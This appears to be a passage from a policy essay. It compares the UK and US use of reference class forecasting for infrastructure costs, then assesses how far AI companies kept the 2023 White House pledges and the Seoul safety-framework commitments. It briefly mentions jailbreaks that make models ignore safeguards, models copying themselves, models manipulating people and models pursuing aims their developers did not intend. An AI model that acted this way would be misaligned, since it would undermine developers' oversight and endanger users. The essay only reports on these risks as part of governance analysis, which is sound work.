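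It is unclear how much of the fall this explains. Mott MacDonald found an average overrun of 21% when it measured from the award of the contract, so a later starting point could account for about half of the improvement. A separate Treasury study of projects averaging over £100 million suggests the effect is smaller, because it found an average overrun of 37% at the full business case, shortly before the contract. University of Bath researchers found a median overrun of 6%, mostly with contingency included, in 60 generally smaller projects that finished between 1993 and 1998, well before the rule.

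Forecasts were also improving before the Treasury required any correction. Departments reported their construction overruns to the Treasury every year, and the average fell from 37.6% in 1990–91 to 12.0% in 1994–95. Most of these projects were much smaller than Park's, but Mott MacDonald saw improvement among large ones too, which it attributed to better risk management and more careful planning at the start. Some of this progress would probably have continued without the 2003 rule.

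The two British samples also contain different kinds of project. Park's 39 projects were all in transport, 35 of them roads, while Mott MacDonald also studied hospitals, prisons, defence equipment and computer systems. This difference probably does not explain the fall, because the highways in Mott MacDonald's older sample overran by an average of 48%.

Park could include only finished projects, not those that governments had cancelled or were still building in 2019. The excluded projects probably include some of the worst overruns. The American sample has the same gap, so it is more likely to distort Park's estimate of each country's performance than the comparison between them.

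That comparison is fairer in other ways too, because Park measured both groups from the same stage and over the same years. The raw difference is small, with an average overrun of 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in the United States. But American officials had asked for safer budgets, so Park raised the British ones to what they would have been with the same 70% target. British projects came in 4.7% under these hypothetical budgets. The adjustment adds 10 percentage points to the gap between the countries, bringing it to about 12. Some adjustment is reasonable, but this one assumes that the British uplifts are accurate, which is part of what the study was meant to test.

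Park reports a p-value of 0.0322 for this gap, and 0.0854 for roads alone. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Redoing the tests from Park's published averages, spreads and sample sizes shows that the first p-value is based only on gaps in Britain's favour, while the second is based on gaps in either direction. If we count both directions each time, the p-values are about 0.065 for all projects and 0.085 for roads, so neither meets the usual standard. The two results are similar, as we would expect, since roads make up 94 of the 107 projects and their gap is almost the same size.

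The shares of projects within budget give a firmer result, but mainly about the United States. If American budgets had a 70% chance of being met, about 48 of the 68 projects should have met them. Only 36 did, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Britain, officials expected 19 or 20 of 39 projects to meet their budgets, and 24 did. Luck would produce a result at least that good about one time in ten. So American forecasters were overconfident, and there is no sign that British ones were. We can't tell from these figures whether reference class forecasting caused the difference.

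An uplift adds the same percentage to every project in a class, so it can also make budgets right on average without making any single forecast more precise. British results varied more than American ones, with one project finishing 58% under budget and another 176% over.

Larger budgets can increase spending, because managers who know that extra money is available may spend it. Flyvbjerg warned about this in 2004 and suggested making local sponsors pay part of any overrun. Park's data show whether projects met their budgets, but not whether they would have cost less with smaller budgets.

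The improvement did not extend to privately financed projects. The eight in Park's sample overran by 9% on average, compared with 1% for the eleven in Mott MacDonald's. Park suggests that private investors had little reason to submit misleading estimates, so there was less to correct. Both samples are tiny, and the figures may not be comparable because Mott MacDonald counted only the extra capital payments that the government had to make on such projects.

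### A Danish failure and the wider evidence

Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives even though planners had used reference class forecasting. Themsen argues that the many people, tools and documents involved in an estimate all influence it in some direction, so a statistical correction becomes part of the same process and cannot remove the bias from outside.

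One failure cannot show that the forecasts are inaccurate in general, because one project in five should still overrun if planners set budgets at 80% confidence. Themsen's account of how people produce estimates is harder to dismiss. Flyvbjerg had already conceded part of it in his 2004 guidance, where he wrote that placing a project within its reference class takes some intuition, which lets optimism back in.

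Sponsors can also offset the correction by lowering their estimates. A city that wants a budget of £100 million and expects an uplift of 15% can submit an estimate of £87 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that raise this problem. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman, the two people most closely associated with the method, disagreed about how well it would work when sponsors did this. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate errors as well as honest ones, provided that an independent body checked the figures. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman, but the data do not separate honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

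Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed favour reference class forecasting. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, for example, uplifts brought estimates closer to final costs, especially before detailed design. But a study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to switch, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

Much of this research tests the method on finished projects by adding an uplift to the old estimate and checking whether the result is closer to the actual cost. This is a reasonable test of the arithmetic, but the estimators did not know that anyone would adjust their figures, so they had no reason to plan around the uplift. Park's study is more useful here, despite its problems, because British sponsors knew about the rule.

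Caution can also lead governments to reject good projects. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, it would not have improved the group's economic performance. More accurate budgets are valuable only if they lead to better decisions, and Park did not study which British projects went ahead because of the rule.

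The construction researcher Peter Love and his colleagues argue that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting explain cost overruns better than bias does. They point out that the original experiments on optimism studied individuals, while teams usually produce the estimates for large projects. They also point out that some estimators are too pessimistic. Cantarelli and colleagues, one of whom has written with Love, regard the question as unsettled.

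If roads have usually cost about 18% more than estimated, adding an 18% uplift to the next estimate makes sense whether the planners were optimistic, dishonest or unlucky, as long as the next road resembles the earlier ones. The cause of the overruns matters more when a government decides what else to do. If projects overrun because ministers keep changing what they want, a larger budget pays for the changes without discouraging them.

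These corrections depend on having finished projects to compare with. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so researchers estimating the cost of one have to use other novel and complex projects as stand-ins. Anyone assessing the risk that an AI system will cause a catastrophe has the same difficulty. A developer could check its past predictions about smaller matters, such as how often users would get around a safeguard, but there is no record of similar catastrophes from which to calculate an uplift.

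### Why only one of the two countries required it

Sponsors in both countries have a reason to avoid the correction. If one city adds 15% to its cost estimate and its rivals do not, its project looks like worse value when they compete for the same grant. There is good evidence of this incentive in Britain. Mott MacDonald found that sponsors had tailored some estimates to the figure needed for approval, and Flyvbjerg concluded that few people in British transport planning had a direct interest in avoiding over-optimism. Park assumes that American planners behave the same way. If so, the incentive explains why a recommendation was unlikely to work, but not why only Britain required the correction.

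One obvious difference is that the Treasury controlled departments' funds, while the American Planning Association could only encourage its members. It is documented that the Treasury made the rule binding. It is a fairly safe inference that departments complied because of its control over their funds.

The British rule also rested on an official count of past errors. The Treasury commissioned Mott MacDonald's review for the new Green Book and took its percentages from the results. An average overrun of 38% on the government's own projects must have made it harder for departments to claim that their estimates were sound, but I have seen no record of their objections.

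The timing may also have helped. The Treasury had previously allowed for risk through its discount rate, the annual percentage by which officials reduce the value of future costs and benefits. Mott MacDonald criticised this approach because risks vary between projects and because a high rate favours projects that postpone their costs. The Treasury was revising this binding rule just as its consultants offered a replacement, so it did not have to create a new procedure or persuade anyone to follow one.

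American funding is more dispersed. States and other sponsors draw up the plans for their own projects, and Park needed help from the federal Department of Transportation to get the records. Still, Park's description of the system suggests that the federal government had the power to impose the method. Sponsors of large projects that receive federal aid must have a financial plan approved before they can get federal construction money. The department also requires at least 70% certainty that a project will stay within its budget.

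So the United States had a gatekeeper that set a condition on cost forecasts, but the condition did not include reference class forecasting. Dispersed funding may still have made change harder, since states would have had to accept larger budgets for their own projects, but this is a guess. The more direct comparison is between the British Treasury and the federal transport department, since both could have required the method.

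The department told Park in February 2020 that it would like to consider adding other accepted methods once there was enough evidence that they worked. But a recommendation that few people follow produces little evidence. The department could have tried the method on its own finished projects, as the researchers in Turkey did, though that would not have shown how sponsors respond when they know about the uplift.

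The British Treasury required an uplift to cost estimates before it had that evidence. Mott MacDonald had measured the errors in past estimates but had not tested whether an uplift would improve later ones. Eighteen years after the Treasury introduced the requirement, Park compared Britain's results with those of a country that had not required an uplift.

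## The 2023 White House pledges and how far companies kept them

Seven AI companies signed an agreement with the Biden White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept them or to tell the public. The agreement produced no data comparable to the final costs that let researchers check Britain's forecasts.

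### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments under three headings. For safety, companies would have insiders and outsiders red-team major new models, and would share information about dangers and attempts to get around safeguards. For security, they would protect the weights of unreleased models, which are numbers learned in training that anyone could copy to run the model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. For trust, they would help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

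Some parts of the pledges are specific enough to check. The red-teaming commitment lists the dangers companies should look for, including a model's ability to copy itself. Other parts are very vague, such as a commitment to "protecting children".

The pledges also had gaps. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not agreed on when to let the public download a model's weights, or on how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. Companies later tried to fill this second gap with safety frameworks.

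Where the July commitments mentioned models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Analysts at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this left out any new system no more capable than GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without having to red-team them.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for this second round, covered any new model more capable than the same company's previous best, even if it was less capable than the industry's best model. The July definition did not cover models below the industry's best.

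The September text was also looser because companies had to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

The White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. The pledges continued after the revocation because the companies had made them separately from the order.

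### How researchers scored the pledges

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 judgements. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Adobe's image generator Firefly.

Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All four then discussed the cases where the two differed. Two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on 50%, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments and on how unevenly the companies documented their work.

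The indicator for internal red-teaming shows how much the scores depended on interpretation. To earn the point, a company had to distinguish tests by its own staff from tests by outsiders, and the staff tests had to cover misuse, societal risks and national security. Seven companies earned it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but did not earn the point, because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered the three areas. Adobe, Apple and IBM missed the point for similar reasons, and Stability AI missed it because it had not said whether insiders or outsiders did the testing.

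At least five of the nine companies that scored zero had publicly described some kind of red-teaming. The researchers may also have been generous to some companies. They explained that they gave Amazon the point because its staff red-team its AI systems by hand, but they didn't mention the areas over which they denied Salesforce the point.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the harder point for red-teaming that covers every danger on the White House list. Google missed it because its report left out the effects of letting a model use tools. The researchers took this criterion from the July text, which lacks the qualification about relevance that the September signatories accepted. Adobe, which signed in September, scored zero, but it may never have promised to check whether an image generator could help someone build a biological weapon.

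The companies averaged 53% across all the indicators according to the paper's grid of individual scores, or 52% according to its abstract. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The paper's text and grid also differ by several points for a few companies, including Microsoft, so small differences in rank mean little.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
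|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% average is misleading because nine of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images and got full marks by default. The seven that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of these seven already followed a shared industry standard for labelling content.

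The 17% average for protecting weights has the opposite problem, because it counts Palantir among 11 companies with no points. In their detailed tables, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks by default because they did not know of any frontier model it had developed. Counting those marks raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. Palantir's 14 points in the detailed tables include three for weights and four for audio and images, so half of its total comes from promises that did not apply to it.

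The score for rewarding people who report flaws is probably too low. Companies promised either to set up a reward scheme for their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing one. The researchers made each option a separate indicator, so Google got only half marks for expanding its existing scheme. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one of the two, which is enough to meet the pledge on a literal reading.

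The clearest pattern is in public reporting. All 16 companies described what their flagship models or systems could do, which also helps sell them, but only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Several others, including IBM and Nvidia, published safety tests that did not cover such weapons.

### Telling disclosure from conduct

A score of zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, so its strength as evidence of inaction depends on how likely a company that had done the work would be to disclose it.

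Suppose half of all companies run a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model, and 90% of those companies don't disclose it. A company's silence would then lower the chance that it has a programme only from 50% to about 47%. A reward scheme for reporting flaws, however, only works if outsiders know about it. If half of all companies had such a scheme and 95% of those publicised it, silence would lower the chance that a company has one from 50% to about 5%.

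These proportions are invented, but they show why the same score can mean different things. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders, and most of them probably had no working scheme for their AI systems. The low scores for protecting weights are much weaker evidence of neglect, since a company may fear that describing its defences will help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this concern but note that each weight-security indicator had been publicly met by at least one company. For example, Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI had described a system for controlling access to weights. Other companies could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

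A company can also score well despite poor conduct. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Transformer news article published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues' method could not have detected this, because they excluded press reports and judged OpenAI's internal red-teaming on the company's account of a later model, o1. They also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, though they acknowledged that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

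Outside observers sometimes disagreed even about public information. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the grounds that it had expanded the scheme to cover such problems. Their source, a 2023 OpenAI document, predates Stein-Perlman's comments, so a later change in the scheme does not explain the disagreement.

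Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that satisfied the commitments' wording but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a step towards self-copying.

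Companies' own accounts of their compliance are not much help either. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit for sharing only when the information was not already public. Salesforce cited a reward scheme aimed at AI-powered cyber threats but did not say that it covered the company's own AI systems.

### Whether signing made a difference

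The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 43% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models, averaged 74%, against 39% for non-members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the forum five days after the July announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

These comparisons are nearly the same, because all six forum members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, about the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. One company is very little evidence, but its result gives no sign that signing early was enough for a high score.

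The July group's extra time is unlikely to explain its lead, because it had only two months more than the September group and both had at least 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Forum membership raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence for two of the indicators on information sharing. Those indicators make up two of the 30 points, so they can account for only about 7 of the 35 percentage points between members and other companies.

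The pledge may have helped bring about the forum, since the companies had just promised to establish or join such a body. But the four founders were already prominent in Washington's discussions of AI, and they could have planned the forum before they signed. In May 2023, Vice President Harris had invited the heads of the same companies to a meeting, which the White House described as a gathering of companies at the forefront of AI.

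Much of the July group's advantage probably existed before the pledge. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would already red-team their models before release. Officials had also consulted technology leaders about the terms, according to a contemporary news item, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*. Companies are likely to favour promises that fit what they already do. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the commitments suited the July group's business better.

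The scores also include work that the pledge could not have caused. The researchers ran an automated search for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. For Salesforce's point on protecting children, they cite a 2019 source about the company's role in a task force on child abuse material.

The pledges may still have had an effect. A company that already tested its models might have tested them more thoroughly, or kept testing under commercial pressure, because of its pledge. Scores from a single date that cover only signatories cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did or whether companies that already did these things were the ones that signed. To find out, researchers would have to score the same companies on what they had published before July 2023 and compare any improvement with that of similar companies that never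 signed.

### Better pledges and later evidence

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future pledges. The first is to state precisely what each promise is for and what evidence would show that a company had kept it. The White House asked for red-teaming, for example, but did not specify how much would be enough. More precise terms would have prevented some of the scoring disputes, but they would also have been harder to agree on.

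They also want pledges to fit each company's role. Asking a company that builds few models to guard model weights achieves little, as Palantir's two different scores show. A separate 2024 White House agreement on sexual images made or shared without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different kinds of platform.

The last recommendation is that the public should be able to verify what companies do. Six months after signing, each company might publish a report that matches its actions to its promises and shows what it changed as a result. A company that had promised to report would have less excuse for saying nothing, so its silence would be easier to interpret. But Meta's and Salesforce's accounts of themselves suggest that these reports need an outside check. A later American pledge, the 2026 White House accord, provided for auditors and dates.

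Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for already keeping a public page that matched its actions to its commitments. The July 2026 version of that page still describes internal and external red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, and information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum. Its labels link these practices to the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, but not to the 2023 White House pledges. Anthropic may not have abandoned the older pledges, since the later ones cover much of the same ground.

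The page also describes two-party controls on Anthropic's models and a check on each user's access. In 2024, Anthropic did not receive the point for limiting access to model weights because its published policy did not specifically mention weights. The newer description might earn that point, but it would not show whether Anthropic had tightened its security or only described it more fully.

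## The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks in Western and Chinese companies

The White House pledges committed companies to testing their models but not to acting on the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

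### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement. Its text, available in the AI policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the eight White House commitments in much the same words and adds commitments on risk thresholds. Each company would decide what level of severe risk it would not tolerate, explain how it chose that level, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below it. If no safeguards were good enough, the company would not develop or release the model, with no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead.

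The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They set their own thresholds and promised to consult their governments only "as appropriate". They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. They could change their approach as long as they published the changes and their reasons. No outside body was responsible for checking whether they complied.

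The agreement also covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the maker of a weaker model could argue that the thresholds did not apply to it yet. The White House pledges had a similar loophole. But all sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by a fixed date, so outsiders could see who had missed the deadline, which was rarely possible with the 2023 pledges.

### From a test result to a response

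Meta's rules on cyberattacks show how a threshold works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by outside experts, summarises the version Meta published in April 2026. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works out scenarios in which a model could help cause them. It rates a model High if releasing it could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios, and Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so.

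To choose a rating, testers first give the model simpler cybersecurity challenges. Meta rates any model that scores below a set threshold as Moderate or lower. Testers give models that do better harder challenges, which help decide whether they are rated High.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has levels called High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises security controls and safeguards against misuse and against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development. OpenAI does not clearly say which test results would put a model at either level.

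Even within one framework, some thresholds are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Meta sets out the steps that lead to a cyber rating for two of the three outcomes it worries about. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises a mix of automated tests, red-teaming and human studies but discloses no benchmark or passing mark, so outsiders would have to take its rating on trust.

Companies also disagree about how bad an outcome has to be to count as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI uses more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A biological attack that killed 200 people would meet Anthropic's and xAI's definitions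 but fall well short of OpenAI's.

### Who published a framework

Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so the pledge was not their original reason for writing one.

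The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported about a week after the Paris summit that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept their promise by the deadline. More companies published frameworks later, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025.

Some of those twelve may have joined the pledge late, because the UK government added further organisations to the agreement's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. At least eight of the twelve were original signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Cohere and G42. So eight to twelve of the original sixteen had published a framework ten months after the deadline.

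Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Lax regulation is an unlikely explanation for Mistral, since the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. The institute's reviewers noted that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. If the leaders believe what they say, they would see little point in writing a policy on those risks.

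### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul agreement at the summit, though the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and found strong similarities and some identical wording. Both sets of companies promised to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety.

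Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The identical wording is good evidence for this, because two groups facing the same technology might both promise red-teaming but are unlikely to describe it in the same words by chance. Presenting the idea as a domestic initiative also fits a pattern. In 2023, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

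But the Chinese drafters did not copy the central part of the Seoul agreement, which was setting limits that a model should not cross and deciding what to do if it did. The Chinese text gave more attention to securing data and critical infrastructure, and it included a provision on open-source models, a Chinese strength. Singer suggests that the government wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to be restraining it so soon after a crackdown on technology companies.

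A later version, from July 2025, was somewhat closer to the Seoul text, asking companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had signed these commitments, but none of the three had published a framework by June 2026. However, Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Z.ai's chief executive had also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. None of the leaders of the other eight companies in the index had done so.

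The frameworks may be missing because Chinese companies answer to the state and have less use for policies of their own. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) cautioned that publishing such policies is much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had rules for advanced AI when the United States and Britain had none. The winter edition (2025) added that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

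But those rules don't address the same risks as the safety frameworks. A Chinese provider must remove illegal content that its model generates and report it to the authorities, but the rules don't determine what the company should do with a model that could help someone build a weapon. The explanation also fits DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, better than Z.ai, which signed and promised a framework as the other signatories did.

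The domestic commitments may still matter more than their wording suggests. The industry alliance behind them takes guidance from the Chinese industry ministry. Singer points out that the alliance's working groups made recommendations and drafted a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that this work became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably treat the 2024 commitments as a preview of regulation. It might also wait for the regulation, an attitude one of the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity".

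### What the graders found

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

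The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, but some of the gaps are serious. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, wording too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken its commitment.

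The Future of Life Institute used a looser method, in which seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute gave them evidence it had collected up to 3 June 2026, let them weigh it as they liked, and averaged their grades.

| Company | Country | Pledge signed | Latest framework, as of June 2026 | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Seoul | April 2026 | B− |
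| OpenAI | United States | Seoul | April 2025 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (American owner) | Seoul | April 2026 | C |
| Meta | United States | Seoul | April 2026 | C− |
| xAI | United States | Seoul | August 2025 | D |
| Z.ai | China | Seoul and Chinese | None | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Chinese | None | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | Chinese | None | F |
| Mistral | France | Seoul | None | F |

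Z.ai and Alibaba avoided an F without publishing anything, because reviewers gave some credit for signing pledges and having safety teams. This makes the bottom half of the table hard to interpret. Both gradings put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute's panel did only the scoring for this part of the index. The institute took the indicators and some of the evidence from SaferAI.

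Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had written down their commitments, not whether they kept them. The institute's separate grades for risk assessment come closer to measuring conduct, because they cover tests that companies had run. The five companies with frameworks received grades from C+ to D−, while all four without one received an F. Writing a framework may push a company to test more, or a company that already tests may find a framework easier to write. Some of the difference may also reflect how much companies disclosed, since the panel relied mostly on public information.

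The leading companies had large gaps in their testing too. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model made people better at causing harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time, so any danger from that internal use arose before the outside testing was complete. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, though a safety framework is supposed to provide one.

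### Promises to pause become conditional

Companies have revised their frameworks several times, usually adding detail while weakening the promise to stop. OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews how a model could cause severe harm, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

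Anthropic made the most discussed change in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its framework, it replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry and stated that it did not commit to following them alone. It had previously promised to pause even if nobody else did, but now promised only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. The same revision introduced a regular report on the risks of Anthropic's systems, due every three to six months whether or not a new model is coming out, with some outside review.

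The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework covers more dangers than earlier versions, including models that manipulate people, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and risks from the company's own use of its models before release. It also includes alert thresholds, meant to warn the company that a model is approaching a dangerous level. But one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google had effectively voided earlier versions' promises to pause.

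Meta made similar changes in its April 2026 revision, which described more fully how harm might occur and included a section on losing control of a model. Reviewers credited these improvements but found that Meta had also weakened its commitment to pausing and narrowed the range of risks it covered.

The companies' main reason is competition. If one developer holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one, the public faces much the same danger and the cautious company loses business. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

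This reasoning is sound for each company, but it makes the whole group's promises depend on developers that have made none. Suppose four developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor releases something comparable. If a fifth developer that has promised nothing releases one, all four can follow without breaking their word. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, because standards could fall across the industry while every company still met its own.

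The new conditions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul agreement. The signatories promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, regardless of what others did. They reserved the right to change their approach but promised to publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that companies had weakened without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes, outsiders often could not tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat.

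### Learning or cheap matching

Companies might have published frameworks because they learned from their competitors' frameworks how to manage risk better. They might also have published them because the leading developers had, and a few pages of policy take little work to write. If companies were learning, the best practices should have spread along with the frameworks.

By the end of 2025, companies mostly had not adopted the best practices in one another's safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion and calculated that a framework combining them would score 54%, three times the median. Everything in that combined framework was already in writing at some company.

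The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median was 20%. It was narrowest in analysing risk, at 39% and 17%, where even the leaders are still working out what to do. Governance should be easier to learn, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. But only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These are also the practices that would most restrict a chief executive who wanted to release a model quickly. Most companies seem to have copied the least burdensome parts of a framework, much as some European governments did with regulatory impact assessment.

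This conclusion is tentative, because some of the frameworks were less than a year old and a company might add an auditor later. A smaller developer might also have looked at Anthropic's arrangements and decided that it did not need them. The leading companies have plausibly learned something, since their frameworks have become more detailed with each version. But there is still little evidence that a framework prevents harm, so companies have had little to learn from except how others drafted theirs.

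Low cost does not fully explain why some companies published frameworks either, because a framework would have been just as cheap for Mistral and Z.ai. The companies that published must have expected some benefit that these two did not, and part of that benefit was probably legal. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching deadlines in American and European law, and Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for such laws. Any framework that a company published or expanded after those laws passed is therefore doubtful evidence of voluntary spread.

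The conditions about rivals may have spread more readily than the good practices. OpenAI adopted one in April 2025, Anthropic followed ten months later, and by June 2026 reviewers saw a similar retreat at Google and Meta. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks "across the board". The order of events fits that view, but all four companies faced the same commercial pressure and might have reached the same position separately.

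### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text of this kind asks for much less than the Seoul agreement. King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed principles in confidential talks with the participants. Ditchley published the principles on 4 December.

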